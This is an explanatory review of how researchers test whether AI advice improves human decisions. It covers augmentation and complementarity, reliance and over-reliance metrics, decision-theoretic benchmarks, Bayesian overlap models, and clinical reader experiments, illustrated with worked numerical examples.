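# Measuring whether AI advice improves human decisions

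## Why an accurate AI may not improve decisions

Many organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) as an adviser. A program reads an X-ray, a court file or a job application and proposes an answer, and a doctor, judge or recruiter makes the final decision. The usual evidence for such a program is its accuracy, the share of test cases it answers correctly by itself. But an accurate program may not improve a doctor's decisions, because she may ignore good advice, accept bad advice, or get good advice mainly on cases she would have got right anyway.

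To answer it, researchers compare three ways of deciding the same cases: the human alone, the AI alone, and the human with AI, where a person sees the AI's advice and has the last word. The comparison allows two tests. *Augmentation* means that the human with AI does better than the human alone. *Complementarity* means that the human with AI does better than both the human alone and the AI alone. Some papers call this synergy, among them Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*

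Augmentation is the test for a hospital that will keep its doctors in charge regardless and wants to know whether the software helps them. Vaccaro and colleagues accept it as a useful measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. Complementarity matters when automation is a real option, because a combination that scores below one of its parts is worse, at least on accuracy, than that part alone. The two tests can give different results. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, an AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying birds. People spotting fake reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so the advice helped a good deal, but the AI alone would have done better. People classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which passes both tests. Across all the experiments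 that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, AI assistance on average passed the augmentation test and failed the complementarity test.

### A worked example

Suppose a person and an AI each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. The person answers first, then sees the AI's answer, then decides.

| Who is right before the advice | Cases | Final decision right | Final decision wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 65 | 65 | 0 |
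| Only the human | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Only the AI | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Neither | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 84 | 16 |

A person alone gets 75 cases right, and the AI alone gets 85. In 20 cases only the AI is right, and the person accepts its answer in 14 of them. In 10 cases only the person is right, and they switch to the AI's wrong answer in 5 of them. With the AI's advice, the person therefore gets 84 cases right, nine more than they would alone but one fewer than the AI.

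The general rule follows from counting changes of mind. Let *a* be the number of cases in which the person swaps a wrong answer for the AI's right one, and *b* the number in which the person swaps a right answer for the AI's wrong one. Then

score with AI = score of the human alone + *a* − *b*,

which here is 75 + 14 − 5. The assisted person beats the human alone whenever *a* is larger than *b*. To beat the AI as well, *a* − *b* must exceed the AI's lead over the human, which is 10 cases, and 14 − 5 falls one short. The second condition has an equivalent form that is often easier to use: the person must override the AI rightly more often than wrongly. Here the person makes five right overrides and six wrong ones.

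A more accurate AI can improve a person's decisions and still leave the person further behind the AI. Suppose an upgrade lets the AI solve the five cases that neither party solved before, and the person still accepts 70% of the right advice. The AI's score rises to 90, but the assisted score rises only to 87.5. A more capable AI can also make a person less accurate. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Bennouna, 2026) shows this in a model of a worker whose evidence overlaps with the AI's and who counts the shared part twice. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) finds conditions under which a less accurate AI helps people more, because its stated confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

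*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves the general form of the two conditions, assuming that a person never departs from an answer on which human and AI agree. It then counts the outcomes in seven clinical studies in which clinicians answered before seeing the advice. In one, 12 radiologists judged knee MRI scans with a simulated AI. The radiologists alone were right 76% of the time, the AI alone 80%, and the radiologists with the AI's advice 77%. Only the AI was right in 284 readings, and the radiologists switched to its answer in 46 of them. Only the radiologist was right in another 223, and they switched to the AI's wrong answer in 21. The advice therefore helped a little, because it led them to correct more errors than it introduced. They still did worse than the AI alone, because they overrode it wrongly 238 times and rightly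 only 202 times.

Complementarity appeared in three of the seven studies. In those three, clinicians alone were more accurate than the AI, and in the other four the AI was more accurate. Campagner and colleagues explain the four failures by a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but their counts seem to fit better with clinicians overriding the AI too often when it was right. In those four studies, clinicians yielded to wrong advice in at most 16% of the cases where they had been right, and they rejected between 59% and 84% of the advice that would have corrected them.

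The assumption about agreement does not always hold either. In 16 readings in a study of spinal X-rays, orthopaedists abandoned a right answer that the AI had also given. In another 10, they reached a right answer that neither they nor the AI had given at first. A full account has to include such cases alongside *a* and *b*.

### Reliance, and how to count it

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines the *reliance level* as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two would have decided differently. In the worked example, the person follows the AI in 19 of 30 such cases, or 63%. Counting only disagreements matters because the person's final answer matches the AI's in 89 of the 100 cases, but in 70 of those the person already held that answer.

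A reliance level measures how often people follow the AI, not whether they follow it in the right cases. With the same 19 acceptances, the final score could be as low as 74 (if the person accepted all ten wrong answers) or as high as 94 (if they accepted none of them). So researchers also count two kinds of mistake. *Over-reliance* is following wrong AI advice when one's own judgement would have been right, which happens five times in the example. *Under-reliance* is rejecting correct AI advice in favour of one's own wrong judgement, which happens six times.

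Studies define these terms differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found three competing sets of definitions. Ten of the experiments counted every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, even when the person's own answer was also wrong. Under that rule, the example contains ten over-reliances instead of five, so over-reliance looks like the main fault even though under-reliance is slightly more common. Guo and colleagues describe a related contradiction in published work, in which assisted people score below the AI, which suggests that they rely on it too little, yet the researchers blame over-reliance based on their case counts. Guo and colleagues propose comparing a person's reliance level with the level that would score best.

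*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two further rates that measure the mistakes separately. Relative reliance on the AI is how often the person switches to the AI's answer when only the AI was right (14 of 20 cases, or 70%). Relative self-reliance is how often the person keeps their own answer when only they were right (5 of 10 cases, or 50%). Computing either rate requires knowing what the person would have answered without the AI, which is why 20 of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis asked for an answer before showing the advice. But people who have already committed to an answer may treat advice differently from people who see it immediately, as users of real software often do.

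*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is one cause of over-reliance. A count of over-reliance does not prove automation bias, because a person can check the advice carefully and still find a wrong answer persuasive. *Algorithm aversion*, a distrust of machine advice as such, is one possible cause of under-reliance. The cause matters when choosing a remedy, because making people more willing to accept advice may raise both *a* and *b*. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), an early study of complementarity with more than 1,500 participants, found this pattern when the AI explained its suggestions. The explanations raised people's accuracy where the AI was right and lowered it where the AI was wrong, with minimal net gain over simply showing the AI's confidence.

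### What a study can measure

So far, "right" has meant a correct decision. But studies of AI advice report several different measures, and readers can easily mistake a result on one for a result on another.

| Measure | What the study records |
|---|---|
| Model accuracy | How often the AI's own answers are right |
| Agreement with the AI | How often people's final decisions match the advice, or move towards it |
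| Quality of the work | Graders' marks for a report or memo: completeness, clarity, reasoning |
| Correctness of the decision | How often the final decision is right, with and without the AI |
| Outcome for the person affected | What happens afterwards, such as illness, survival, rearrest or performance in a job |

Fryback and Thornbury proposed a more detailed ladder of this kind for radiology in 1991. Its levels, from lowest to highest, are technical performance, stand-alone accuracy, the radiologist's performance with and without the software, the choice of treatment, the patient's health, and the costs to society. According to *Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology*, success at each level is necessary for success at the next but does not guarantee it. Most of the evidence concerns the lower levels. *Artificial intelligence in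 radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) examined 173 AI products on the European market in March 2023. Of these products, 66% had peer-reviewed papers, and only 31% had a paper that went beyond feasibility and stand-alone accuracy. None of the 21 studies covered by *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a review from late 2026, assessed patient outcomes.

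A good result on one measure does not guarantee a good result on the next. An accurate AI does little to increase agreement if people distrust it, as the knee radiologists did. People can agree with an AI and still produce poor work if they copy its conclusion but leave out the reasons a colleague would need. A grader may give high marks to a well-organised legal memo that reaches the wrong conclusion. Whether a decision counts as correct depends on what the study treats as the right answer, and even a correct decision may not improve the outcome.

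### Reference standards

A *reference standard* is whatever a study treats as the right answer, such as a biopsy, the majority vote of an expert panel, or a later event. A weak standard distorts the AI's score, the human's score and the difference between them.

Studies in dentistry show how much an AI's measured accuracy can depend on the standard used to judge it. Apical periodontitis is an inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root, and ordinary dental X-rays miss much of it. When compared with tissue samples from human cadavers, a single digital X-ray view revealed 27% of the diseased roots, and a three-dimensional scan revealed 89%. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) examined 44 studies of AI systems for this disease. In 34 of them, the standard was a human reading of the same image the AI analyzed, or its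 origin could not be established. One commercial product found 92.3% of the lesions when human readers of the same images set the standard, but 47.9% when the standard was a three-dimensional scan read by specialists who did not know the AI's answer. Other differences between the two evaluations may explain some of the gap, but are unlikely to explain all of it.

A study of AI advice can be misleading if dentists' readings of X-rays both train the AI and define the right answers. A dentist who moves towards the AI's answers then also moves closer to those dentists' readings, so her score improves even if she finds no more disease. If she spots a lesion that they overlooked, her answer counts as an error.

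Disagreement among the experts who set the correct answers can also hide differences in skill. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that if three experts in five choose the majority answer, another equally good expert should match it only about 60% of the time, which is close to a coin toss. They tested this on 500 chest X-rays labelled by a panel of five radiologists. Three other radiologists agreed with the majority 95% of the time where the panel was near unanimous and 63% where it split three to two. In spotting medical devices such as tubes, the three radiologists led two recent general-purpose AI models by more than 22 points where the panel agreed, but trailed the models slightly where it split. Advice that improves decisions could therefore show no benefit in a study made up mostly of disputed cases. Elangovan and colleagues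 recommend reporting results separately by how far the panel agreed.

### From a correct decision to a better outcome

Even with a sound standard, we can judge only whether a decision was correct, and a correct decision may have little effect on outcomes. In colonoscopy, for example, software marks possible polyps on the live video, and doctors remove polyps because some of them turn into cancer. *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy* (Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025) drew on 44 randomised trials with more than 30,000 participants, which suggest that the software may increase the number of positive findings. No trial gave direct evidence on cancer. A simulation of 100,000 people over ten years suggested little or no effect on cancer cases or deaths, and there was weak evidence of more repeat colonoscopies.

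Accurate AI may not improve decisions in colonoscopy, probably because the additional growths it finds are mostly harmless. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), a trial with 1,356 participants, found a significant rise in detections only in one exploratory subgroup. Tiny growths accounted for the rise, and although each detection was correct, the result for patients was more intensive follow-up.

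Experts disagree about what to do with such evidence. Foroutan, Vandvik and their co-authors made a weak recommendation against routine use. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE) made a weak recommendation in favor, citing possible but limited reductions in cancer and deaths while acknowledging the same burdens. They disagree about how much a small and uncertain benefit is worth, and measuring detection cannot settle that question.

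### Is complementarity the right standard?

Some philosophers doubt that complementarity should be the goal of human-AI work. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) set out the objections in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*. In its standard form, complementarity is a yes-or-no property that holds on a set of cases if the person with AI makes less error than the better of the two alone. In the worked example, the person with AI makes 16 errors in 100 cases and the AI alone makes 15, so complementarity fails. It would have held if the person had accepted two more of the AI's right answers. The measure also does not distinguish a narrow pass from a large one.

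Complementarity can be measured only after the fact, because computing it requires the right answers, which nobody has when a decision is due. It is also relative, so a poor doctor and a poor program can achieve it by doing slightly better together than either does alone, even if their joint results are still poor. An overall gain can hide a loss for one group of patients.

Ferrario and colleagues accept all this but argue that complementarity has a different role, as evidence that a process is reliable. They start from reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Here the process is the person and the AI working together by a fixed procedure. A patient or regulator can use a history of complementarity in deciding whether to accept the results of that process. Complementarity isn't necessary for reliability, because a person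 who always deferred to an AI that never erred would be part of a reliable process without improving on the AI. It isn't sufficient either, so the evidence has to include other things, such as outside validation, trained users and monitoring after deployment.

This seems a good answer to the objection that complementarity is measured on past decisions, since most evidence of reliability also comes from past performance. But a software update or a change of staff may produce a process with no record at all, and Ferrario and colleagues accept that such instability weakens the evidence. A good record gives the patient a reason to trust the doctor and AI together, but it does not tell the doctor whether to override the AI in a particular case.

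A simpler way to meet the objection about size is to report the gain itself. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) does so for people managing stock with a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The assisted people scored 0.534 on average, against 0.484 for the better of the human alone and the AI alone, a gain of about 10%. Ferrario and colleagues would also subtract the burden of the interaction, such as time, at a rate that each institution must choose and defend. Suppose checking the AI's advice takes a minute per case and prevents one error in 100 cases compared with the better party alone, so that preventing each error takes 100 minutes. This would be worthwhile for a hospital willing to use two hours of a specialist's time to prevent one such error, but not for one willing to use only an hour.

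## Theory: how much advice can add, and how the gain is lost

To judge how well a person used AI advice, researchers need to estimate the best score that the person and the AI could have reached together. For example, a gain of one correct decision in 100 is good if the advice could have added only two, but poor if it could have added ten. Guo and colleagues derive their estimate of the best score from statistical decision theory, the mathematics of choosing well under uncertainty.

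### The best possible score

They treat each case as a choice between two recommendations, the person's own first answer and the AI's. They then imagine an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, knows how often each source is right in similar cases, and always picks the answer more likely to be right. The table gives the four scores they compare, calculated for the earlier example of 100 yes-or-no questions.

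| Score | Whose score it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| R₀, the baseline | The better of the human alone and the AI alone | 85 |
| R, the benchmark | The ideal decision-maker | 95 |
| Rᵐ | An ideal decision-maker who must follow the AI as often as the real person did | 94 |
| B | The real person with AI | 84 |

The gap Δ = R − R₀ is the most that combining the two sources can add. Guo and colleagues split the real person's shortfall into two parts, each a fraction of that gap:

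reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / Δ

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / Δ

*Reliance loss* comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and *discrimination loss* comes from following it in the wrong cases. If the two losses add up to less than 1, the person with AI has done better than either the person or the AI alone.

In the example, the human and the AI disagree on 30 questions, and one of them is right each time. Someone who could always tell which would add those 30 to the 65 that both get right, for a benchmark score of 95. That is 10 more than the AI scores alone. The person followed the AI in 19 of the 30 disagreements. Someone who follows it that often can score at most 94, by accepting 19 of the AI's 20 right answers and keeping all ten of their own. The person scored 84. Dividing each loss by the gap of 10 gives a reliance loss of (95 − 94)/10 = 0.1 and a discrimination loss of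 (94 − 84)/10 = 1.0, so almost all the shortfall comes from poor discrimination.

A realistic benchmark would be lower than 95, because no one can always tell who is right. Suppose the only clue is the type of question. The AI is right in 16 of the 18 disagreements on types where it is stronger, and the human is right in eight of the other 12. The ideal decision-maker follows whoever is stronger on that type, and scores 65 + 16 + 8 = 89. The gap between the benchmark and the AI alone shrinks from ten cases to four. With no clue, the best she could do would be to follow the AI every time, and the gap would be zero.

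Guo and colleagues calculate an upper and a lower estimate of the benchmark. For the upper estimate, they treat the recorded cases as the whole population, so the ideal decision-maker can learn the answer to any case with unique features. For the lower estimate, they group similar cases and let her learn only which source does better in each group.

### Why counting bad acceptances can mislead

Guo and colleagues object that the usual case-by-case count of over-reliance classifies each decision by its result. If the AI is right in 90% of disagreements of a certain kind, a person should follow it in all of them, yet one in ten of those acceptances will count as over-reliance. The count also gives every mistake the same weight, whether the AI was nearly as likely to be right as the person or far less likely.

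Under Guo and colleagues' stricter definition, a person over-relies if they follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would, and under-relies if they follow it less often. If the ideal decision-maker could always tell when the AI was right, she would follow it in 20 of the 30 disagreements, so the person who followed it in 19 slightly under-relies. If she could go only by the question type, she would follow it in 18, and the same person slightly over-relies. In both versions, following the AI at the wrong rate loses at most one case in 100, which is why Guo and colleagues prefer to measure the loss in score.

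They applied these measures to three published experiments. In the first, Lai and Tan (2019) asked people to spot fake hotel reviews with various kinds of AI help, and concluded that more help from the AI led to better decisions. But the AI was so much better than the people that even the ideal decision-maker barely beat it. Participants also followed it so rarely that, even if they had chosen the best cases in which to follow it at that rate, they would still have scored below the AI alone. The experiment could therefore hardly have shown complementarity, however well people chose. People who saw the AI's accuracy had about the same reliance loss as people who saw a heatmap explaining its answer, but they were better at choosing when to follow it.

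In the second, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, participants answered questions from a law school admission test with an AI about as accurate as they were. They achieved complementarity but captured only a small part of the gap. The original researchers suspected that explanations had caused over-reliance. Guo and colleagues agree that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but find that this caused very little of the loss. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so making people more sceptical overall would address the smaller problem.

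In the third experiment, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) asked people to predict whether defendants would be rearrested. Some participants saw the AI's prediction along with the case, and others answered first and could revise after seeing it. The two groups were about equally accurate, but their baselines and benchmarks differed, and the people who answered first did better relative to theirs. They had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss, which suggests that answering first helps people follow the AI at a better rate but doesn't help them choose which cases to follow it on.

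The framework allows only a choice between the two answers, so it does not suit estimates such as prices, where people often settle somewhere in between. It also does not show whether discrimination loss arises because people misjudge the AI or because they misjudge themselves, and these problems call for different remedies.

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) drops the restriction to two answers and measures how much an ideal user could improve her score with a given piece of information. In data on 5,524 people judging whether videos were fake, the AI's predictions carried about 65% of the value of all the available information, and people's own judgements carried about 15%. The decisions people made with the AI's help carried about 30%, so people left much of the information in the AI's predictions unused.

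In an experiment in the same paper, 421 people guessed house prices with help from one of two AIs. The AIs were about equally accurate, but one used two features that the researchers had disguised so people could not interpret them, so its predictions contained more information that people did not already have. This AI reduced people's errors by 6.2 percentage points, only slightly more than the other's 6.0. The gap widened to 6.9 against 5.3 when the screen also highlighted the features that supplied the AI's new information. New information seems to help much more when people can see which features it comes from, although the researchers had built the new information into the task.

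### New information and double counting

These measures show how large a loss is, but they do not explain why people make it. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, propose a model of the cause. They prove that

error of the human alone − error of the human with AI = value of the AI's new information − behavioural penalty.

The value of the new information is how much an ideal user's decisions would improve if she added the AI's advice to what she already knew. The behavioural penalty is the average distance between her decisions and the real person's. If the penalty is larger than this value, advice makes decisions worse. The equation holds for measures such as squared error, but not for a simple count of right and wrong answers.

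An AI's information can be much more or less useful to a person than it is alone. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. Among 100,000 people, each flags 70 of the 100 who are sick and 999 who are healthy, so a flag from either means a 6.5% chance of disease, which may be too low to justify treatment. If the doctor and the AI use unrelated evidence, both will flag 49 sick people and about ten healthy ones, so a flag from both means an 83.1% chance, high enough to justify it. If the AI reads the same X-ray the same way the doctor does, its flag adds almost nothing to hers.

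Amin and colleagues describe this difference with an *overlap coefficient*, λ. They model the evidence as a pool of separate cues, some available to the human and some to the AI, and define λ as the share of the AI's cues that the human already has. They then assume that the human shows *correlation neglect*, which means she treats the AI's advice as independent of her own evidence. As a result, she counts the shared cues twice and mistakes agreement for confirmation.

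For estimates of a quantity, the model gives the exact result. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H that of the human's evidence and τ_A that of the AI's, where precision is one divided by the variance. With T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A, the expected squared error of the human with AI is

1/T + 2λτ_A/T².

The first term is what the error would be if the two sources were independent. The second is the error that overlap adds, partly because the AI provides less new information and partly because of the double counting. The table applies the formula to three AIs of increasing precision, with τ₀ = τ_H = 1 and 70% overlap. Lower numbers are better.

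| AI precision | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI | Ideal user with AI | Best of the first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.512 | 0.486 | Human alone |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.489 | 0.459 | Human with AI |
| 1.3 | 0.500 | 0.435 | 0.470 | 0.431 | AI alone |

With advice from the weakest AI, an ideal user would reduce her error from 0.500 to 0.486. But double counting increases the real person's error by more than that reduction, so she does worse than she would alone, which Amin and colleagues call *impairment*. The middle AI produces complementarity. The strongest AI still improves her decisions, which is augmentation, but the AI alone does better than she does with its advice, and they call this region *automation*.

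This sequence depends on the overlap λ. If λ is below ½, even a weak AI helps, and there is no impairment. If λ is above ½ + τ_H/(2(τ₀ + τ_H)), which is 75% here, complementarity never occurs, and the best choice switches directly from the human alone to the AI alone as the AI improves.

Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is inevitable if AI keeps improving and people do not learn to use it better. In their model, however, an AI stops improving once it has used every cue available to it. If a doctor's examination of the patient reveals enough information that is not in any record, the AI may never do better alone. The model also implies that training people has limited value once an AI is far ahead. In the last row of the table, perfect use of the AI would reduce the error to 0.431, barely below the AI's own 0.435.

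*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, by the same six researchers, extends the model to yes-or-no decisions and adds trust, meaning the weight a person gives the AI as a fraction of the ideal weight. Low trust can protect people who double count. With full trust, a more capable AI can lower accuracy once overlap exceeds 50%. The paper also estimates trust from records of 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with one of two 2024 language models, GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. AI assistance raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, yet people gave the AI only 0.285 of the ideal weight. At that level of trust, overlap would have to exceed 86% before a more capable AI could lower accuracy.

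GPT-4o alone did better than people using it, and ideal trust in its advice would have recovered about 2.6 points of accuracy for them. With the weaker model, ideal trust would have recovered almost nothing. The data provide much less evidence about correlation neglect itself. Overlap was fairly low, so people who ignored it would have behaved much like people who allowed for it.

### No guarantee without knowing both parties

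An ideal user knows how her own errors relate to the AI's. Most real users know at best how reliable they and the AI each are separately. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that this is not enough to guarantee that combining the two judgments improves accuracy.

Peng and colleagues' theorem concerns yes-or-no questions for which the human and the AI each state a probability. Both are *calibrated*, meaning that, for example, when either gives an 80% chance of yes, the answer is yes in 80% of those cases. A fixed rule turns the two probabilities into a final answer. Peng and colleagues call a rule *reliable* if, in every possible set of cases, it is at least as accurate as the *less* accurate party. They prove that any reliable rule in effect always follows the same party, except when the other party states 0% or 100%, because a calibrated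 party is never wrong when it is certain.

A small example shows how a sensible rule can fail.

| Human's probability of yes | AI's probability of yes | Cases | Truly yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 35 | 35 |
| 80% | 1 in 3 | 15 | 5 |
| 1 in 3 | 80% | 15 | 5 |

Suppose a human and an AI judge the same 65 cases, and both are calibrated. The human gives an 80% chance of yes in 50 cases, of which 40 are yes, and a one-in-three chance in the other 15, of which five are yes. The AI's probabilities follow the same pattern, but the two never both say no to the same case. Each alone gets 50 cases right. If they settle disagreements by following whoever is more confident, the answer is always yes, which is right in only 45 cases. Averaging the two probabilities gives the same result. Answering no whenever they disagree would get 55 right, but knowing this requires records of how often yes was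 correct for each combination of their answers.

The theorem is about the worst case, so it does not show how often ordinary rules fail. Campagner and colleagues describe it as showing that complementarity is generally impossible for rules that use only the two parties' overall accuracy. This seems to misstate it in two ways, since the rules use a probability for each case, and the theorem excludes only a guarantee of complementarity. Peng and colleagues point to two ways around this limit. If the parties' errors are independent, as in a jury whose members judge separately, combining their answers can reliably help. Otherwise, someone has to learn from data when each party does better. A hospital could also give one party the final say and let the other override only obvious mistakes.

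Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask what a person must know to be sure of gaining. Their decision-maker might be a scientist who uses an LLM to predict the results of experiments. She can cheaply compare its predictions with her own, but finding out which are true is expensive, so she does not know how good the AI is. She wants a rule that never does worse than ignoring the AI, whatever its quality within a plausible range, and sometimes does better. For numerical predictions scored by squared error, with normally distributed errors, such a rule exists only if

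γ < δ × (share of the variation in the human's predictions that is noise).

Here γ is the largest plausible covariance between the human's errors and the AI's, and δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's predictions and the truth. If the human and the AI tend to err in opposite directions, γ is negative, and relying on the AI is safe as long as its predictions have some link to the truth. Safe reliance requires a better AI or a worse human if the two tend to err in the same direction.

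Byun and Wilder found that GPT-5's errors had a correlation of 0.96 with those of human forecasters on questions about future events, and 0.22 on predictions of the results of 43 survey experiments. They also tried prompts meant to make the model think differently from people. Only one, which asked for contrarian reasoning, produced a negative correlation, and only on the survey experiments. That prompt made the model's predictions less accurate, but it improved the combination of human and AI predictions, whose squared error was 6.5% below the best achievable from the human predictions alone. Byun and Wilder combined the predictions by formula, so the result shows the gain that was available, which people given the same predictions might not have achieved.

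### Conditions on who corrects whom

The theorem of Peng and colleagues covers rules that use only the two probabilities. A doctor also sees the patient, and Campagner and colleagues allow the final decision to depend on anything about the case, but they need to know the outcome of every case. They call the two conditions from the worked example *Human Correction* (right overrides outnumber wrong ones) and *Algorithmic Correction* (right switches to the AI's answer outnumber wrong ones). If people never depart from an answer they share with the AI, Human Correction alone determines whether complementarity occurs when the AI is more accurate, and Algorithmic Correction alone does when the human is.

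Campagner and colleagues also prove a version that allows people to abandon an answer they share with the AI. Let *m* be the number of cases in which they abandon a right shared answer, minus the number in which they abandon a wrong one. Right overrides must then outnumber wrong overrides by more than *m*, and right switches must outnumber wrong switches by more than *m*. In the study of spinal X-rays, *m* was 16 − 10 = 6. The orthopaedists made 45 right overrides and nine wrong ones, a margin of 36, and 38 right switches and five wrong ones, a margin of 33. Both margins exceed 6, and the orthopaedists were right 88% of the time with AI, against 79% alone and 78% for the AI.

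These conditions also distinguish complementarity from appropriate reliance, which means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. In a study of ulcerative colitis, clinicians with AI advice scored higher than the AI and higher than they had unassisted. They did so even though they seemed to under-rely on the advice seriously, rejecting 345 of the 519 pieces that would have corrected them. They still did better because they started out more accurate than the AI and also rejected most of its wrong advice.

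The conditions require a question with a yes-or-no answer that someone can establish, and a record of what people thought before the advice. A hospital can use them to identify which count to improve, but cannot use them to predict whether a new display or a training course will improve it.

### What theory needs from data

These results don't show how people change their minds. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) tested one common assumption about this. They showed 377 people photographs of faces and asked for the probability that the person in each photograph was over 21. Participants then saw an AI's verdict, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their estimate. This produced 60,252 pairs of before-and-after estimates.

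Models based on Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, predict that advice changes people's beliefs most when they are unsure and least when they are nearly certain. Participants instead changed their beliefs most when the AI contradicted a confident belief, less when they were unsure, and hardly at all when it confirmed a confident belief. Two simpler rules predicted these changes better than a Bayesian model with correlation neglect, although a model of that kind had fitted radiologists' reactions to AI better than 11 alternatives. Under the first rule, people move a fixed fraction of the way towards a typical belief that fits the AI's verdict. Under the second, they move part of the way towards the nearest belief that fits it, and don't move if their own belief already fits.

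Telling some participants how the AI had been trained and how accurate it was did not change the overall pattern, though only 44% of individuals met all four of the researchers' tests for the pattern. The experiment does not refute the model of Amin and colleagues, because they assume that the AI passes on the full strength of its evidence, and these participants saw only a verdict. But it means that a model that describes doctors reading probabilities may not describe people reading a one-line alert.

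## Experiments with doctors on test cases

Much of the evidence on how professionals use AI advice comes from experiments in which doctors diagnose test cases. In a *vignette* experiment, doctors read a summary of a case. In a *multi-reader* experiment, many radiologists read the same set of images. No patient's treatment depends on the answers, so researchers can choose which doctors see the advice and compare every diagnosis with a reference standard.

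### How the experiments are built

The simplest design randomly assigns some doctors to work with AI and others without it. But doctors differ a lot in skill, and with a few dozen in each group, these differences can hide a modest effect. Researchers can instead randomise the cases, so that each doctor handles some with AI and some without and serves as her own comparison. *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence*, the registered plan for a large radiology experiment, gives this as a reason for having each radiologist read under every condition. Even with this design, small effects take a lot of data to detect. According to *Reporting Summary* (Rajpurkar, 2024), that experiment needed at least 4,000 readings, based on a pilot in which AI improved accuracy by 1.5 percentage points.

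In a stricter version, the same doctor reads the same case both with and without AI, which also removes differences in difficulty between cases. However, the doctor may remember the case. The radiology experiment in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) therefore had a *wash-out period* of at least two weeks between readings of the same X-ray. This seems to have worked, because radiologists moved towards the AI's answer when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session.

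A quicker method is to record the doctor's answer, show her the advice and let her revise. This gives the counts the theory requires, of answers that changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong, but some of the improvement may come from looking at the case twice. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 doctors judged 40 cases alone and then judged them all again the same day with an LLM's suggestions, so the before-and-after difference combines the effect of the suggestions with the effect of a second look.

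A doctor's first answer, given before seeing the AI's advice, may also be worse than their normal work. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested 97 doctors on difficult kidney cases. In the AI group, 25.4% of answers were right before the advice and 57.5% after it, a gain of 32 points. But doctors in the group without AI were right 37.2% of the time, so the difference between groups was only 20 points. Perhaps doctors put less effort into an answer they expect to revise. A trial that records first answers therefore still benefits from a separate group that never sees the AI.

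Multiple-choice questions are easy to score, but open-ended diagnoses need human graders, who might favour or mark down answers written with AI. Researchers usually don't tell graders which group an answer came from, although graders might still recognise a chatbot's style. They may also mix in answers that the AI wrote alone.

### A chatbot that outscored its users

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a much-cited trial from late 2023 in which 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. All the doctors could use their normal resources, such as Google or the medical reference site UpToDate, and a randomly chosen half could also use ChatGPT running GPT-4. For each case, the doctors gave three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next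 steps.

The doctors' median score was 76% with the chatbot and 74% without it. After adjustment, the difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8, so a large benefit is unlikely but a modest one is possible. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Taken at face value, this means the doctors would have scored much higher by copying the chatbot's answers.

Goh and colleagues suggest that prompting explains part of the gap. They had refined their own prompt, whereas the doctors received no training. Nine of the 25 doctors in the chatbot group had used the tool at most once before. Doctors who used it more than once a month gained 5 points from access and the others gained nothing, but with so few doctors this difference could easily be due to chance. The doctors may also have seen the right answer and rejected it because it contradicted their first impression. *Augmentation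 or erosion?*, a 2026 review, notes that the trial tested none of these explanations.

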